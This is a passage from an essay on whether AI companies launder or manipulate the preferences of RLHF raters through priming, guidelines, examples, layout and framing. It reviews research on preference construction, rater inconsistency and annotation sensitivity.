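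Rights are the usual protection against such majorities. Goodin calls rights output filters because they block certain decisions, however many people want them. A rule that a model must never produce racial slurs, whatever the reward model's score, would be an output filter. An input filter excludes certain preferences from the count. Goodin prefers input filters because a society that counts people's wish to humiliate others insults those others, even if a right then prevents the humiliation.

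Goodin gives five grounds for leaving a preference out:

- People's choices may misrepresent what they want, for instance because they lacked information or because of how someone framed the question.
- People may agree to give up their meddlesome preferences on condition that others do the same.
- They may wish that they didn't have a preference.
- Their other preferences may imply such a wish even if they don't admit it. Goodin borrows the example of a driver who won't wear a seat belt but whose plans all depend on staying healthy.
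- The reason for counting preferences at all may exclude some of them. If a society counts preferences out of sympathy for people, as the economist John Harsanyi argued, sympathy can't require it to help sadists.

The first four grounds appeal to what the person wants, which is why Goodin thinks laundering can still respect preferences. In Goodin's example, smokers who keep trying and failing to quit give better evidence of what they want by trying to stop than by smoking. The same argument could support discouraging a compulsive gambler from betting, but it supports Alder's priming less easily, because Alder changes its raters' preferences, not the gambler's. A rater who likes the answer with betting tips, and is content to like it, has given Alder no reason of this kind to interfere.

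People also launder their own preferences when they decide things together. Goodin cites reports that Thai villagers gave more weight to the community's interests during meetings about public works than they had when asked beforehand how they would vote. This suggests a designer might get less selfish or spiteful judgments by asking raters what a model should do for everyone, instead of which response they like. The question would still shape the raters' judgments, but they would filter their preferences themselves.

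Goodin accepts that some malevolent preferences would survive, and that policy-makers would have to remove them. So someone must choose the filter, which is the main objection to the proposal. A designer can ask raters whether they regret a preference. But the designer has to interpret the raters' other preferences to decide what those imply, and may be tempted to find that they imply what the designer already believes. Goodin also admits that laundering as thorough as we might want could require ideals that don't come from the people concerned. Chang excludes racist and malicious preferences on a liberal principle of fairness. That seems a more candid way to justify filtering out racist judgments, since a committed racist may not want to change.

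Goodin concedes that policy-makers who override preferences are acting paternalistically, though they only disregard a demand and don't force anyone to act. As a safeguard, voters can later remove officials whose judgment they reject, but raters and users can't vote out a company's designers. Goodin's filter also acts on preferences that people already have, whereas priming changes a rater's answer before the rater gives it. A company that collected judgments from unprimed raters and then discarded those it considered prejudiced could keep a record of what it had removed and let others inspect it, but a company that primes everyone from the start has no such record.

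### Baum on manipulating society's values

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) considers AI systems that would take their values from society as a whole. The designers of such a system must decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to society's values, because what those values turn out to be depends on the decisions. A company faces the same problem if it wants its raters to decide whether it should prime them, because it must first decide whether to prime them for that question.

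Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes the combined values to suit whoever takes it. The definition covers killing one's opponents and asking loaded survey questions, but also teaching ethics, which Baum thinks is generally good. Priming raters to get a preferred result also counts, whether or not the company admits doing it, so Alder and Birch are both manipulating, although only Birch is laundering.

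Even a designer who uses only respectable methods can manipulate the result. Several ways of measuring values are ethically defensible, so a designer could work out which is likely to give the most convenient answer and then defend that method on principle. The published reasons would be sound, but they wouldn't be why the designer chose the method. Baum compares biased systems of this kind to the sham elections that authoritarian rulers hold to look legitimate.

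As a starting point, Baum suggests that manipulation may be good if an existing collective process supports it, if it improves the way the system counts, measures or combines values, or if an independent ethical theory approves of it. It may be bad if the opposite holds. For the collective process, Baum looks mainly to the law, so a statute requiring AI companies to discourage problem gambling would count in favour of the gambling paragraph.

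The paragraph is unlikely to improve the measurement. Baum thinks measuring either people's present values or the values they would hold after fuller reflection is defensible, but a paragraph that describes only ruined families is a poor way to measure either.

The companies could also appeal to an independent ethical theory. If less gambling means less misery, a utilitarian might approve of the paragraph even though it distorts the measurement. Baum doesn't say which test should take priority when they conflict. But the utilitarian defence depends on the harm gambling does, and the raters' votes do little to support it. Baum also suggests that designers could build an ethical standard into a system directly, or combine one with society's values. Alder and Birch could do this by writing their caution about betting into the raters' instructions as company policy.

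## Do raters have settled preferences before they are asked?

Research in psychology and political science suggests that people often answer questions without an existing preference, by forming a judgment on the spot. Birch's paragraph about gambling debts moves a fifth of its raters from the betting tips to the cautious answer, which seems to replace their preference with Birch's. But if those raters had no preference before they were asked, Birch's values may not have displaced anything.

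### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 |
| Big-prize bet | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

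In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. People who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the big-prize bet every time they had chosen the safe one.

Carelessness doesn't explain these reversals. Students chose the safe bet but set a higher selling price on the other in 42.5% of cases, and made the reverse mistake in only 3.1%. Random slips should have produced about as many of each. Students also described their preferences as equally strong whether or not their prices later contradicted them. In another experiment, 14 students played for real money, answered every question three times and heard their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven still reversed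 at least some of their preferences.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods for the two tasks. A price is a sum of money, so people start from the prize and lower it to allow for the risk, but not by enough. When they choose, they have no such starting point and give more weight to the chance of winning.

The experimenters then tried to talk the 11 students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only when the experimenter showed how to exploit them, and two refused to change anything. One student, for example, priced the big-prize bet at 550 points and the safe bet at 400, but preferred to play the safe bet. Someone with these preferences will buy the big-prize bet for 550, swap it for the safe one, and sell that for 401, losing 149 points, and the same trades can then be repeated. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript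 of one interview, the student follows the argument but can't honestly lower the price or claim to be happier with the other bet.

David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit preference reversal, designed their experiments around 13 possible objections, and found it again. Other economists eliminated it in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews this research and concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering. The market results don't clearly refute this, since people may have learned to avoid losing money. A company that dismisses raters for low agreement could likewise get consistent labels from raters who have learned to avoid dismissal.

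Slovic limits the conclusion to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Two replies to a grieving user fit that description, unlike two answers to a sum. Slovic also describes reversals outside betting. In one study, people tended to pick cleaner air over a better computer when asked which was worth more, but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% reversed in this way. RLHF designers similarly choose whether raters pick the better answer or score each one, so the same raters could produce different reward models depending on which they are asked to do.

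### The same outcomes in different words

Preferences can also change when the task stays the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain rescue was chosen by 72% of participants.

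A second group of 155 people read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people tend to avoid risks when outcomes look like gains and to take risks when they look like losses.

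If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have answered differently under the other wording. The rest may have had a preference that held under both wordings. Neither wording is obviously neutral, so the experiment can't show which answer those who would have switched preferred, or whether they preferred either.

### No opinion, or several

Some people may give an answer simply because someone asked. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea, called the non-attitude, to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that Americans often gave unrelated answers to the same policy question in successive interviews. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side after two years, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Converse suggested that some people had firm opinions and the rest answered at random. If 30% had firm opinions, half of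 the other 70% would take the same side by chance, for a total of 65%. Party loyalty was much more stable than any of these policy opinions.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) explain the instability differently in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They assume that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer from whichever ideas come to mind when asked. On this account, an answer reflects a small sample of the considerations a person holds, so the same person may give the opposite answer on another day.

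An invented example shows how priming could work on such a person. Suppose a rater in the gambling task has ten relevant thoughts, of which six favour the betting tips and four favour caution. Three of them come to mind at random, and the majority decides. The rater will then choose the tips in 80 of the 120 possible draws, or about 67% of the time. If the paragraph about gambling debts guarantees that one of the three thoughts is cautious, the rater will choose the tips only if both of the others favour them. That happens in 15 of the 36 possible draws, or about 42% of the time, so the paragraph makes caution the more likely choice without giving the rater any new thoughts.

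Whether the paragraph distorts raters' views depends on what they thought before reading it. If a rater had ten conflicting thoughts, the paragraph misrepresents that mixture, but a rater with a non-attitude had no view to distort.

### How consistent are raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets to check whether people rate similar prompts consistently. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had judged, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. By that standard, people were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

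Some of these differences are probably reasonable. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompts were identical but the chatbot's replies differed, so one reply may have been better. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and only three of those are the same request in different words. In another pair, one request is about winning the trust of children under 12 online and the other is about teenagers, and a careful rater could well find the first more harmful.

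The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. People scored the two items in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The overall rate of such contradictions is uncertain, because an appendix reports about 55% for a much larger pool of PRISM pairs.

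The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which somebody had scored exactly the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They sorted these into four classes:

| Class | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A greeting in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
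| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | Repair the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The researchers selected only cases where people had contradicted themselves, so the 57% is the share of non-attitudes among those cases, not among all ratings. The sample also can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves. The researchers devised the classes and assigned the cases to them by judgment. One of their main tests for a non-attitude was whether the content gave anyone a plausible basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 cases of greetings and other small talk in that class.

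Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values. The researchers classed three as constructed preferences, one as genuine and none as a non-attitude. The sample is tiny, but it doesn't support the idea that raters have nothing in mind when they judge questions of value. It fits Zaller and Feldman's picture better. The reply about Kanye West, for example, could seem balanced or evasive, and either thought could have come to mind first.

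### A quality filter that moves values

A designer may want to remove inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that this can change the verdicts, even though it looks like a neutral technical step.

One analysis of the PluriHarms ratings measured each rater's consistency within themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each theme, it divided the variance of the rater's scores by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores requests on that theme more alike than chance would produce. The more consistent half of the raters judged requests to be about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Raters' inconsistency correlated with their average harm scores at −0.65.

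The researchers then simulated small panels by drawing five raters at a time and taking a majority vote on whether each request was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority for 18.6% of requests. In their appendix, they count 17 reversals when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent ones did, so it isn't clear whether the 18.6% refers to the first group alone. Either way, a model trained on the filtered votes would learn a stricter standard of harm, even though no rater had changed their mind.

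Ghafouri and colleagues treat the lenient judgments as less reliable. But their measure favours raters who give similar scores to everything on a theme, and doesn't test whether raters would give the same answer twice. PluriHarms includes two questions about household objects that people use for self-injury, one of which adds that the asker wants to avoid the risks. A rater who gives both questions 90 will look more consistent than one who gives the safety question 30 and the other 90. Yet Ghafouri and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the safety question should get the lower score. The filter may therefore favour people who judge a request by its subject over people who judge it by its purpose, which is a difference in values.

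Raters' demographic, political and psychological characteristics predicted almost none of their inconsistency, so a designer who checked that the filtered group had the same mix of ages and politics would probably not notice the shift in verdicts. The study also leaves open whether filtering improves a reward model. A designer who filters this way should at least compare the verdicts before and after, because the public can't tell from "we removed unreliable raters" that the standard of harm became stricter.

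### Raters who don't notice that their choice has changed

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters know what they have chosen. The method comes from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice for another. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some of the choices, Wu showed the selected reply on a new page and asked the person for a reason. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected reply instead.

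Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, so 91% went unnoticed. One participant had chosen a reply explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other reply, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, the same participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The written reasons are more mixed than the 91% suggests. Wu used AI models to sort them and then checked the results by hand. In 69 cases (34.5%), people who reported nothing wrong gave a reason that matched the reply they had originally picked. In 42 cases (21%), the reason matched the swapped reply on the screen. Most of the rest were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it." About a third of the time, people seem to have remembered something about why they chose as they did, even though they didn't object to the swap.

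The swap tests memory and attention as well as preference. The page showed a single reply with no label, and people may not remember which of two unfamiliar texts they just picked, even if they had a good reason for picking it. Labelling companies don't normally swap choices, so the experiment doesn't estimate how many real labels are wrong. It suggests that asking raters to explain or confirm their choices is a weak check on whether those choices were their own. A rater who has absorbed a designer's priming could explain their choice as fluently as one who hasn't.

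Wu's other main experiment tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Before training, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of Anthropic's published comparisons. The average gap between the two answers' scores halved when 16% of labels were swapped for a small reward model, and when 33% were swapped for a larger one. Accuracy, meaning how often the model scored the originally preferred answer higher, changed little. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

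Accuracy holds up because random errors shrink a majority without reversing it. If 60% of raters prefer answer A and someone flips 30% of the labels at random, A still wins with 54% of the labels (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). A briefing that moves people in one direction can turn the same 60% into 40%, as Birch's paragraph did. Wu measured accuracy against labels that nobody had tampered with. A company that briefed all its raters would have no such labels, and its reward model could agree closely with test data containing the same shift.

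Errors did more damage when Wu concentrated them on the closest comparisons. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the small model reversed about 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when Wu flipped the 30% with the largest gaps. Raters are also likely to have the weakest views on close comparisons, and a briefing is likely to influence them most there.

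### If there was nothing to distort

These findings suggest a defence of shaping. To show that a designer has replaced the raters' values with its own, a critic must be able to say what the raters valued before. If raters form their judgments during the task, the answer they give without priming is no more their own than the answer they give with it. The unprimed answer also depends on the wording of the question, the order of the replies and what the rater read that morning. A designer can't remove every such influence, as defenders of nudging also argue, and choosing influences carefully seems more responsible than leaving them to chance.

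Slovic quotes a version of this argument about surveys that ask what a clean river or a wetland is worth. On this view, survey designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". Applied to RLHF, this view would make preparing raters a normal part of finding out what they think.

The argument fails wherever raters have settled views, and they often do. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer rest on stable preferences. Political opinions also vary in how settled they are. Zaller (1990) found in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* that reframing a question changed the pattern of support in two of four issue areas. In a later essay, he acknowledged that the model in his 1992 book had overlooked some attitudes that are harder to shape.

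Preferences that shift may later return to where they were. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences changed while they made a decision, but that these changes had faded a week later, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. They conclude that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But if the preferences returned to a baseline, people already had some preferences before they began deciding. If a briefing sways a rater for 15 minutes, a model trained on the rater's choices from that time keeps what it learned even after the rater has returned to their earlier view.

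Even if a rater has no baseline, some influences would still be better than others. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in both respects. When the researchers showed the combined outcomes to another 86 people, all of them chose the better combination.

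Doing that addition changes people's choices, but it is easy to defend without knowing what they preferred beforehand, because it helps them see what they are choosing. Birch's one-sided paragraph can't be defended this way, since a paragraph about people who enjoy a small weekly bet could push raters the other way. Slovic similarly advises that the process of constructing a preference should be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness, and cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean's view that doctors who help patients form their preferences must avoid dominating them.

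Chance influences also differ from a designer's because they partly cancel out across many raters. One rater is tired, another has a brother who gambles and a third has just won $50, but their combined answers still carry information about the population. A paragraph that the designer shows to every rater pushes them all the same way, so hiring more raters won't remove its effect. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who prefers answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a designer can reasonably train on. That percentage is a fact about the person, and a designer who shows only the contexts that favour B misreports it. Whether a designer can estimate the percentage by asking the question in several ways is a separate problem.

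The no-baseline argument also gives designers the most freedom where raters are easiest to steer. People with firm views on gambling will probably keep them after reading Birch's paragraph. Those with weak or conflicting views will change them, and under the argument this does no harm because they had few settled views to override. On a new or difficult question, most raters could be in this second group, and the designer could then obtain almost any majority it wanted.

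If Birch's raters had no view about betting advice, Birch didn't override them. But its statement that "human raters preferred" the cautious answers would then be more misleading, because Birch would have supplied nearly all the reason for that preference. In Coyne's terms, the raters' choices couldn't be evidence of an opinion they didn't hold.

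## How much do instructions and guidelines change the labels?

If raters form many of their judgments during the task, much of the content of those judgments may come from the designer's written guidelines. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested this on hate speech in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone judged the same 200 Twitter posts.

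| What the group had to decide | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they personally felt the post was hateful | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post met the criteria for hate speech | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Whether the post met the criteria for hate speech | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement using the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Detailed guidelines raised agreement by about 20 percentage points. The short definition had no measurable effect, and raters who had it disagreed about much the same posts as raters who gave their personal view.

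The figures also give a rough idea of how many posts each group called hateful. For the group with detailed guidelines, a kappa of 0.78 implies chance agreement of about 0.71. If s is the share of labels that are of the rarer kind, two labels picked at random match with probability s² + (1 − s)², which is about 0.71 when s is 0.17. The same calculation gives about 0.20 for each of the other groups. It assumes that the percentages measure agreement between pairs of raters, as is usual with kappa. So the guidelines probably changed the number of hateful labels very little, but made raters agree more about which posts were hateful. A designer who compared only the totals could easily conclude that the guidelines had no effect.

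In terms used by Röttger and colleagues, and later by Kirk and colleagues, the detailed guidelines were prescriptive and the question about personal feelings was descriptive. Like a detailed survey, descriptive labels can show which items people disagree about, or help estimate how acceptable users would find a model's decisions. Prescriptive labels suit a company whose model has to apply a content policy consistently. Röttger and colleagues don't rank the two approaches, but they object to datasets whose designers never chose between them, because the labels neither survey people's beliefs properly nor apply a single belief.

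The group given the short definition produced labels of that kind. A company that trained a model on them could make the reverse of Birch's misstatement by claiming that the model applies the company's definition of hate speech, when the raters had mostly applied their own.

### What higher agreement measures

The jump from 74% to 94% has two possible explanations. Raters may have understood "hateful" in different ways until the guidelines got them all to answer the same question, which would be better measurement. Or they may have set aside their own views of the posts to follow the guidelines. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the raters with detailed guidelines gave only the verdict the guidelines called for.

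Researchers could learn more by asking the same raters both what the guidelines require and what they themselves think. If the answers mostly match, the guidelines have probably clarified the question, but if they differ, the raters are applying someone else's rule.

Raters' obedience is not a defect if they are meant to apply the designer's judgment. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under prescriptive guidelines as a sign that raters have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have gaps. Under descriptive guidelines, they say, agreement shows at best how subjective the task is, not how good the labels are. The same 94% can therefore be a success for a project that wants raters to apply the designer's judgment and a warning for one that wants raters' own judgments.

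Agreement among raters also affects how much higher a reward model scores one answer than another. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 between two answers when they follow their own opinions, and 95 to 5 when they follow a detailed rule. The fitted gap between the answers' scores rises from ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41 to ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94. The reward model then learns the company's rule as a nearly unanimous preference, even though the raters' own opinions were divided.

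One advantage of detailed guidelines over subtler ways of shaping raters is that they state the belief raters are applying, so other people can read and dispute it. But this only works if the guidelines are made public. Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators became public in 2021 because a whistleblower shared them.

### What guidelines leave to the raters

Even long guidelines don't settle every case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes each comparison of two answers as a small act of interpretation, in which the rater decides what the user meant, which principles apply, and which should give way. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much room this leaves for judgment. They call that room discretion, by analogy with the discretion of judges.

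Buyl and colleagues used two public sets of human comparisons, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither came with a full list of the principles behind it, so they borrowed 21 from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which reply in each pair followed each principle better, or whether neither did. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured a reply, or there was what they call consensus, meaning at least one principle favoured a reply and none opposed it.

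When two principles favor different answers, the rater's choice shows which one took priority. Buyl and colleagues counted these choices for each pair of principles, then used the Bradley-Terry formula to give every principle a weight, much as a reward model scores answers. If helpfulness won 30 of 100 conflicts with avoiding harm, its weight would be about 0.85 lower than that of avoiding harm. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom. No principle won every time. Buyl and colleagues point out that the low rank of helpfulness fits the purpose of that part of the data, which was to avoid harm. The ranking therefore partly reflects the task the designers set.

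PKU-SafeRLHF shows the effect of the question more directly, because its raters judged which reply was more helpful, which was safer, and which was better overall. The ranking of principles implied by the overall choices ordered about 26% of pairs differently from the helpfulness ranking, and about 32% differently from the safety ranking. Buyl and colleagues infer that these raters took "better" to mean helpful more than safe. That inference is shaky, because each figure has a standard error of about four points. But the overall ranking differs a lot from both of the others, and the differences come from changing what raters had to judge about the same replies.

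Buyl and colleagues found that when there was a consensus among the principles, raters went against it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because the raters had never been asked to apply this list, and a single principle can count as a "consensus" if the other 20 don't favor either response. Buyl and colleagues also accept that GPT-4o's reading of the principles is open to dispute. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, departed from the same consensus 15.6% of the time in Anthropic's data. Some of the raters' departures were surely careless, but others may reflect values missing from the list or a different idea of cruelty.

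Raters' comments give a better sense of what they bring to the task. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, had 637 people judge AI-generated images for harm and collected 5,372 optional comments. A classifier found moral language in 24.4% of the comments and none in the instructions, but it missed most moral language in tests, so the true share could be quite different. Raters took distorted faces as signs of pain, although the task didn't mention image quality, and many judged the written prompt despite instructions to focus on the image. Wang and colleagues say that guidelines shape which images raters flag, but they didn't compare different guidelines, so they couldn't measure by how much.

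Where guidelines are vague, the labels reflect the values of whoever was hired. In Wang and colleagues' study, for one image whose prompt involved a racial slur against Black people, every Black rater called the image safe and every other rater called it unsafe. If a company had no rule about such images, its labels would depend on which raters it hired. It couldn't fairly claim to be neutral, because it chose those raters.

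Recruiting a cross-section of the public would help but is expensive to do well. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. They mention one project that had 641 raters but covered only 15 examples.

### Worked examples

Designers often add examples to make a guideline concrete, and people may copy more from them than the designer intended. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for testing whether AI models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the test questions after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one dominant word pattern, such as "How long did...", and so did about 60% of the questions the workers wrote. Workers exaggerated the pattern in one dataset, QUOREF,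 where questions asking for a name made up 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the questions they wrote.

"How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, so this overlap alone doesn't prove that the samples caused the pattern. Parmar and colleagues therefore had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions when the students had seen samples and in 38% when they hadn't. For the name pattern, the figures were 32% and 8%. Ten students is very few, but the results suggest that the samples caused much of the pattern and the task caused some of it.

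The effect also appeared in the scores of AI models. Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the datasets, using only questions that fitted the dominant pattern. Smaller models then scored an average of 55.9 out of 100 on new questions that fitted the pattern and 42.2 on those that didn't. Larger models scored 54.5 and 50.0. The comparison somewhat overstates the larger models' advantage, because only the smaller models' average includes DROP, a dataset of arithmetic questions where the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8. Without DROP, the smaller models' average falls by about a sixth instead of about a quarter.

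When the researchers trained T5 models on all the questions, the gap narrowed to about 7% for the smaller models and 3% for the larger ones. BART, another model family, kept a gap of about 10% at both sizes, so using a larger model doesn't reliably narrow the gap.

These workers were writing questions, while raters in RLHF mostly choose between answers, so the percentages don't transfer, though the mechanism plausibly does. If the better answer in nine of a designer's ten examples also happens to be the longer one, raters may start rewarding length, even though nobody decided that they should. Reading the rules in the guidelines wouldn't reveal the problem. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random selection from a large and varied pool of examples, which would at least stop one accidental pattern from influencing everyone.

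### Layout and order

Kern and colleagues kept the definitions and examples constant when they compared five layouts of their labelling task. They use the term annotation sensitivity for the effect of collection methods on labels and on the models trained on them. Each layout produced its own mix of labels:

| Layout | Tweets marked as hate speech | Tweets marked as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
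| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single screen gave the lowest rates for both questions. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout, since it takes the fewest clicks. Question order mattered less, changing the rate of hate speech labels by under two points. In an earlier experiment they cite (Beck and colleagues, 2022), order changed the rate by about seven points, so designers can't assume a standard correction for it.

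Kern and colleagues also compared the majority label for each tweet across layouts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between layouts on hate speech was only 0.48 to 0.60. Some of that disagreement would have occurred even with the same layout, because each majority came from three people and another three would often have voted differently. Agreement between the models trained on the labels was higher, at 0.75 to 0.84, probably because training averages out some of the effect of who happened to judge each tweet.

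The effect of layout would hardly have shown up in ordinary tests. The five models were about equally accurate at detecting hate speech, scoring from 0.68 to 0.70 on a test set that combined all the layouts. Models also did no better on test labels from the layout they had been trained on.

Kern and colleagues offer two interpretations of these differences. The layout may introduce errors, if each tweet has a correct label, or the labels from different layouts may be equally valid, in which case the designer has changed what "hate speech" means by changing the layout. The second interpretation matters more for the charge of laundering, even though the designer may not have intended the change. A designer could also choose a layout for the results it produces, which is the kind of manipulation Baum describes, and readers couldn't tell from the published guidelines whether this had happened.

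### Telling raters that their answers train an AI

A designer can change people's choices just by telling them what the choices are for. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 of them that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

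The 110 people in the training group refused unfair offers, meaning $3 or less, more often than the other 103 did. The two groups treated fair offers alike. Refusing an unfair offer cost a player at most 15 cents, since players received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that the AI was learning from them, and some may have behaved differently because they felt watched.

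A second experiment found the same behaviour in people training an AI that only others would meet, so the prospect of better offers from a fairer AI later could not explain their choices. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported the effect across five experiments. According to Government Technology, people who came back two or three days later kept playing the same way, even after the researchers told them they were no longer training an AI.

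In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers had people train an AI to respond to offers. Accepting unfair offers would have earned the most money, both immediately and in later sessions, but people refused them. The researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when training AI. That doesn't quite follow, since someone who had thought hard about fairness might also refuse.

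Whether this change in behaviour spoils the data depends on what the designer wants to know. Someone deciding whether to take $3 is deciding about their own money, but if they know an AI will learn from their answer, they are also deciding how it should treat people. Telling raters this distorts the evidence if the designer wants to predict what people accept in daily life. If the designer wants people to decide how an AI ought to behave, not telling them would get answers to the wrong question and keep them ignorant of what their work is for.

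The announcement doesn't tell raters which values to favour, and they may not favour good ones. Lauren Treiman warned in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that "other people might have different agendas". The lasting effect also makes a neutral comparison group harder to find, because many crowdworkers have probably trained AI systems before. Even those told nothing about training may bring habits from earlier jobs.

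### From hate speech to chatbot answers

None of these experiments randomly assigned raters to different instructions for comparing a chatbot's answers. The closest evidence is the difference between the helpfulness, safety and overall choices in PKU-SafeRLHF, but this comes from one dataset and depends on how GPT-4o interpreted the principles. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* collected individual opinions but had no second group that used a rubric. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied the wording of the preference question, but only in their grid-map driving task.

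The effects may be at least as large in chatbot data. Kern and colleagues cite survey research showing that question wording and order affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts, and "which answer is better?" is often a matter of opinion. It is also vaguer than "is this hate speech?", which leaves more for a detailed rubric to specify. However, no plausible instruction would make raters prefer an obviously bad answer to a good one.

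Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite D'Alonzo and colleagues (2026) for the view that collecting preferences is a form of survey design, because raters' choices depend on the instrument used to measure them. Some researchers already work this way. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people compared the behaviour of self-driving cars on a form that avoided the words "first", "second", "left" and "right", in case these favoured one option. They also had to say how confident they were and why.

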